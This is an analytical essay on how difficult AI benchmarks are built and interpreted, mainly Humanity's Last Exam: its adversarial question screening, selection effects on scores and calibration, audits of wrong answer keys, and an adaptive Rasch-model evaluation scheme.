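Adversarial builders look for items that a model fails. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose looking for items that it passes about half the time. They use the Rasch model, the simplest item response model, in which all items have the same discrimination:

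$$P_{mi} = \sigma(\theta_m - b_i).$$

In this model, one answer gives $P(1-P)$ units of information about ability, where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer. That is 0.25 when the tested system has an even chance and 0.0475 when it has a 5% chance, so about five answers to the harder item give as much information as one answer to the easier item. If a system always fails an item, its answers give almost no information about how far short it falls.

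Their procedure, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, covers four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and not giving in when a user pushes back against a correct answer. It works like this:

1. Nine open models, with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, answer each candidate item 40 times.
2. The program keeps an item if at least one model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, and fits the Rasch model to give each item a difficulty.
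3. A new model answers items close to its estimated ability, and the program updates the estimate as it goes.
4. If the new model is stronger or weaker than all nine, the program searches for new items that it passes about half the time, by combining a plain request with additions that make it harder, such as a length limit. The nine original models then answer these items too, which places them on the existing scale.

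This avoids the unfairness in the example of models A and B. A model can contribute items without scoring zero on them, because its result depends on the items' difficulty, not on the share it passes. When Wang and colleagues removed any one of the nine models and refitted the scale, the order of the items barely changed (rank correlation of at least 0.978). In the search for new items, stronger models generally received harder ones.

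But the scale assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every model, an assumption that Bowman and Dahl's objection calls into question. If the search finds an item that exploits a quirk of one model, the other models will pass it easily, and the scale will rate it as easy. Something like this seems to have happened with harmful requests. The search was supposed to find items that each model passed half the time, but the shared scale predicted that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would pass 83% of the items found for it, and that Mistral-Nemo would pass 71% of its own.

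The estimates for outside models are also less certain than their standard errors suggest. On harmful requests, Falcon-H1R-7B was far above the range of the nine original models. Its estimated ability was 3.60 from all the original items and 4.91 from a selection the program chose. Adding the new items brought the two estimates much closer together, at 3.28 and 3.12, but the first had fallen by 0.32, about ten times its standard error of 0.03. The nine reference models and five outside models were all open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so these experiments don't show how well the scale would extend to the much stronger commercial systems that now serve as adversaries for expert exams.

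## Expert exams screened against frontier models (2024–2026)

Language models now correctly answer more than 90% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects, so it can hardly separate the strongest ones. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI responded with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Academics, rather than crowd workers, wrote its questions, and a question could be included only after leading commercial models had failed it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues presented it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The organisers' revised account in the journal *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), dropped the word "final".

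### How a question got in

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Others ask for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription or the steps of a chemical reaction.

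A question went through five steps:

1. The contributor writes a question with one short, checkable answer, or with at least five options, and adds a detailed solution. The answer must not be easy to find on the web.
2. The submission site puts the question to the adversary models. For a question with an image, these are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. For a text-only question, o1-mini and o1-preview also answer.
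3. If the question needs an exact answer, every model must get it wrong. If it is multiple-choice, one model may get it right, because that could be a lucky guess.
4. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field grade the question and suggest improvements.
5. The organisers and expert reviewers pick the best questions for the exam.

The site logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 questions. Reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates. The organisers published 2,500 and kept others private to check later whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

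This is human-and-model-in-the-loop collection, as in ANLI, but with a single round and better-qualified writers. Contributors could revise a question and try again. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change details such as the number of options. Adding options makes lucky guesses rarer, but it also helps a question pass the screen even though the problem itself is unchanged. If six models guess at random among five options, there is a 66% chance that at most one is right. With ten options, the chance rises to 89%.

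HLE's human check was weaker than ANLI's, where other workers labelled every item that had fooled the model. HLE's reviewers judged whether a question followed the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify the whole solution because many questions were too specialised.

### Why the first scores were so low

The organisers then ran the finished exam on the screening models and some others. The calibration error in the last column measures the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

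| Model | Part in the screening | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | adversary | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | adversary | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | adversary | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | adversary | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text only) | none | 8.5% | 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | none, released later | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none, released later | 21.6% | 72% |
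| GPT-5 | none, released later | 25.3% | 50% |

The organisers took the low accuracy as a sign of a marked gap between models and human experts, while acknowledging that it was partly by design. For the models used to screen questions, the low scores were almost entirely a result of the screening. GPT-4o's 2.7% does not measure how much it knew about chemistry or classics, because most of the questions it answered correctly had been screened out.

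The models used to screen the questions still scored above zero on the exam, which the organisers attribute to randomness. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and the screen recorded only its result at the time. Suppose six models each have a 20% chance of solving a certain question, independently of the others. There is a 26% chance that all six fail and the question gets in, and each model would still have a 20% chance of solving it when retested. The multiple-choice rule also lets in questions that one model really can answer.

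The organisers could have removed such questions by testing the models repeatedly, as was done for ImageNet-A with ten crops of each photograph. They left them in and warned that small rises close to zero are not strong evidence of progress. Guessing alone could produce scores of that size. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, so a program that guessed among five options and left everything else blank would score about 4.8%, which is higher than three of the four adversaries in the table.

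Selection also distorts the calibration figures. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 80 right. If an exam keeps only the 20 it got wrong, the model appears to be 80% confident and always wrong. The figures for the models used in screening therefore can't establish the organisers' conclusion that models fail to recognise when a question exceeds their abilities, though it may be true. GPT-5's 50% is better evidence because GPT-5 wasn't used in the screening.

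HLE also has no measured human score to compare with the models' scores, unlike SWAG, HellaSwag and *Beat the AI*. No one person could take an exam in over a hundred subjects, but specialists could have answered samples from their own fields without seeing the answer key.

### From 8% to 61%

Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches the web for five to thirty minutes before answering, scored 26.6%, as Fortune (2025) reported in February. The exam had more than 3,000 questions at the time. Scale AI dates the final set of 2,500 to April 2025, after a programme that paid people to report errors. The organisers also ran models with search tools to find questions that search made easy, and removed those whose answers a person could easily find. The scores of leading models hardly changed.

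These are some of the milestones since then, together with the first scores:

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | all questions |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% | text only |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 26.6% | earlier, larger set, with web search |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | all questions |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | highest score at the time |
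| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | text only |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | text only |

The 48.4% comes from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* and the 55.5% from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of commercial models. The company gives each model 2,158 text-only questions once, and another language model compares the answers with the key. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because text-only scores leave out the questions with images and access to web search changes the test. But differences in conditions couldn't plausibly account for a rise from 8% to 61%. Anthropic released a newer model on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the record may have changed again.

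Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) launched with a prediction from its organisers that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science reported in February 2026 that the record was still just below 50%, so the prediction was only slightly too early. It was far more accurate than the forecast HellaSwag's builders made, and HLE stayed difficult for much longer than HellaSwag.

Some of the gain came from letting models work longer on each answer. The organisers grouped the answers of six reasoning models by length and found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling in length, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. Models may write their longest answers to the questions they find hardest, so the fall doesn't prove that more reasoning does harm.

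### Screening models and later models

DeepSeek R1 played no part in screening HLE's questions, and it scored 8.5% on the exam, close to o1's 8.0%. The two models are roughly comparable, since R1 came out in the same month as the exam and uses long reasoning as o1 does. If the questions had mostly exploited quirks of the screening models, R1 should have scored much higher. The difficulty therefore carried over almost completely to a model outside the panel, more fully than in most of the AFLite tests where Phang and colleagues varied the adversary.

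The comparison is imperfect because R1 answered only the text questions. R1 may also share gaps with o1, since both learned from much the same web text. The o3-mini result points slightly the other way. OpenAI finished that model too late for the panel, and it scored about five points more than o1 despite being a small model. It could have scored higher because it wasn't used to screen the questions, or because it reasons better about mathematics, which makes up 41% of the exam.

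Comparing the screening models with models released later is harder. The later models are more capable, and the questions weren't selected for their mistakes, which also raises their scores relative to the screening models'. Being outside the screening panel isn't enough for a high score, though. Claude 4 Sonnet was released after the exam and still scored about the same as o1.

The size of the rise also exaggerates the change in overall ability. The panel screened out about 81% of the 70,000 attempts and let through only about 19%. A new model that solved everything the panel screened out, plus a quarter of what it let through, would score 25% on HLE, up from zero for the panel, but 86% on all attempts, up from 81%. By the same calculation, a score of 61.4% on HLE corresponds to 93% on all attempts. These figures are rough, because the 81% is the combined result of six models, many attempts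 were revisions of the same question, and reviewers later discarded most of the questions that passed. They still show how a screened exam magnifies progress at the edge of what the screening models could do. This makes the exam sensitive to differences between strong models, but a 50-point rise does not mean that a model can now answer half of all the expert questions it previously couldn't.

Models released after the exam have another advantage, because their developers could download it. The organisers therefore list these models separately. The organisers also have a private set of questions, which could show whether these models' scores on the public set are inflated, but the *Nature* article gives no scores on the private set.

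### The dispute over chemistry and biology

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology answers. It ran its literature-search agent, Crow, on all 321 text-only questions in the two fields and also had independent experts assess answers (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its check, called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

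Ríos attributes the errors to the rule for selecting questions. This is plausible, because selecting questions that a model gets wrong also selects questions with wrong answers in the key.

The organisers had run their own audits. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and repeated the exercise on another 200. Auditors, organisers and the original authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers ultimately estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

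In the *Nature* article, they replied to FutureHouse directly. Their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset found about 18% disagreement. If they had counted a question as faulty whenever a single expert objected, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They gave three reasons for preferring the lower number:

- One reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter and that the others had missed.
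- Some questions rest on a contributor's own experiments, so the published literature can't confirm them.
- Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, while outside reviewers looked for the best answer without regard to the options.

The first and third reasons are good ones, and an agent that searches papers can't easily judge either kind of case. The second is a problem for the exam itself, because the organisers promise that every question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an answer that only the contributor's laboratory can confirm doesn't meet that standard. The discussion with contributors wasn't neutral either, since they had prizes and co-authorship at stake. The true rate for these fields probably lies between the two estimates, and even 18% is high for a test on which developers advertise gains of a few points.

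### A corrected edition

The most extensive correction so far comes from Alibaba and its Qwen team, which develops language models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in two stages:

1. Outside experts judge the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several leading models each try the question eight times, and the checkers compare their answers with the key. Alibaba's own experts then decide. A question passes only if they find nothing wrong with either the question or the answer.
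2. Two independent teams of experts repair each faulty question that can be repaired without changing what it tests. Models may suggest repairs as well. Alibaba's experts choose or combine the proposals, and set the question aside if doubts remain.

They passed 668 questions (27% of HLE) unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of sound questions was higher than 27%, because many of the revisions corrected only the explanation, which nobody uses for scoring. The uncertain questions are concentrated in physics, engineering and the humanities. In those fields, the experts could neither confirm nor reject the answers to between two-thirds and three-quarters of the questions that did not pass the first stage.

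One corrected question concerns a method for producing text faster, in which a small "draft" language model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question asks what share of proposals is accepted if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than all, because graphics cards round numbers differently depending on how they arrange a calculation. Zhai and colleagues changed it to all, as the theory of the method implies. Most models would presumably give this textbook answer, which would have been marked wrong under the original key, though an engineer might defend the original answer.

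They then tested several models on the text-only questions, averaging five attempts per question. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
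| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

From these scores we can estimate how many of the questions had a fault that affected scoring. If a share $f$ of the questions changed and scores on the rest stayed the same, the gain on the whole exam must be $f$ times the gain on the changed questions. For GPT-5.2,

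$$f = \frac{43.3 - 33.35}{52.48 - 14.44} \approx 0.26.$$

Four of the other five models in the table also give 0.26, and DeepSeek gives 0.29, so Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or the answer of about a quarter of the text questions. That share is well above the organisers' 15.4%, although some of the changes only repaired formatting or notation.

After correction, the changed questions were easier than the rest of the exam for most models, and they barely separated strong models from weak ones. Grok scored 43% on them but must have scored only about 24% on the unchanged questions. For GPT-5.2, the figures are 52% and 40%. This is what we would expect if many of the changed questions were fairly easy and had passed the screening only because their answer keys were wrong.

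A less flattering explanation is that the experts may have leaned towards answers that models tend to give, since models helped with both the checking and the repairs. The unchanged questions also seem to include the uncertain ones, some of which surely still have wrong answers, and this would lower scores on the unchanged set. To separate these explanations, experts would have to repair a sample without seeing any model's output. Zhai and colleagues also had an interest in the result, since they tested Qwen models. But Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score rose by 8.2 points, about the same as its competitors' scores, so the corrections don't appear to favour it.

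The six models in the table rank in the same order on both versions of the exam. Wrong reference answers had lowered each model's score by 8 to 12 points. With the corrections, the gap between DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from about five points to just over two. Calibration also improved. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%, so much of its apparent overconfidence there had come from right, or at least defensible, answers being marked wrong.

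Errors in the answer key also limit scores on the original exam. A model that never matches a wrong key can score at most about 85% if the key is wrong for 15.4% of questions, and about 75% if it is wrong for a quarter. Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% may therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks, and faulty questions matter most in the range above it.

The organisers plan to replace questions as this happens, and have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions. Researchers can switch to it when models reach the highest score that errors in the original allow. Dynabench set out to do something close to this in 2020, but each HLE question costs much more: the prizes alone come to $200 per public question, compared with about a dollar for a validated ANLI example.

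### Four other ways to screen

SimpleQA (2024), OpenAI's set of short factual questions, was also screened against strong models, but under one of the loosest rules. Writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question if at least one answer was wrong. A question could therefore pass even if the other three answers were right. GPT-4o still got more than a third of the finished test right, so the test could measure weaker models as well as stronger ones.

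BrowseComp (2025), also from OpenAI, asks for facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check once found. Question writers had to confirm that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of deep research all failed, and that a few simple searches did not find the answer. The finished deep research agent solved about half of the questions at launch. OpenAI had trained it for persistent searching, so the early version's failures poorly predicted how long the questions would stay hard.

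ZeroBench (2025) consists of 100 difficult questions about images. Its builders removed any candidate questions that leading models could answer, and every model they then tested scored zero with one attempt at each question. These scores left plenty of room for improvement, but at launch they didn't distinguish between models. To get some information about current models, the builders also wrote easier sub-questions that cover steps towards the main answers.

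BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025) screened whole tasks instead of single questions. Google DeepMind researchers replaced each of the 23 tasks in an older reasoning test with a harder one that called for similar skills, and kept raising the difficulty until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. Because these models could still get many questions right, this rule doesn't concentrate wrong answers as HLE's does, but it still ties the choice of tasks to the weaknesses of one company's models.

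### What fast gains say about general ability

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why a hard exam is informative for only a while. The power of question $j$ to tell leading models apart at time $t$ is

$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c_t)\,(1 - z_j),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty, $c_t$ is the ability of the best current models, and $z_j$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how far developers or their models have already been exposed to the question. The function $\phi$ peaks at zero, so a question is most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models. This is the same idea as in item response theory, with a penalty for leaked questions.

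HLE's history fits the formula. Its builders chose questions just beyond the models of 2024, which all scored near zero and so could not be told apart. As models improved, they reached the range where the exam separates them well, and scores climbed quickly because so many questions lay in that range. A test with a wider spread of difficulty would have shown the same improvement as a slower rise. The formula can't separate the effect of ability from that of exposure, since a higher $z_j$ and a higher $c_t$ can both produce more right answers. Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacing worn-out questions will become ever more expensive, but their model assumes this rise in the cost of expert work, and their supporting data come from micro1, a platform for hiring experts. HLE's $200 per question offers some support for their claim.

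To learn whether gains on a screened exam reflect general ability, researchers would have to run the same models on questions that passed the screen and on rejected questions from the same writers. If later models improve on the first set and hold steady on the second, they have become better. If they slip on the second set while improving on the first, part of the gain comes from making different mistakes, as Bowman and Dahl warned. HLE's organisers are unusually well placed to run this comparison because their site logged tens of thousands of attempts that the panel rejected. Those questions would need the same expert review as the accepted ones, since writers may have abandoned them half-finished.

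Without such a comparison, the evidence is indirect. R1's score suggests that other models of that generation shared most of the panel's failures, and the stable ranking after correction suggests that the exam ranks strong models reasonably well despite its errors. Neither result rules out that newer models have learned the public questions. If newer models gained as much on the private questions as on the public ones, that would be good evidence against it, and checking would take far less work than writing a new exam.

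Even a real gain on HLE would show improvement only in a particular kind of work. The organisers note that the exam consists of structured academic problems with known answers, weighted towards mathematics and science, and that a high score would not by itself show that a model can carry out research.
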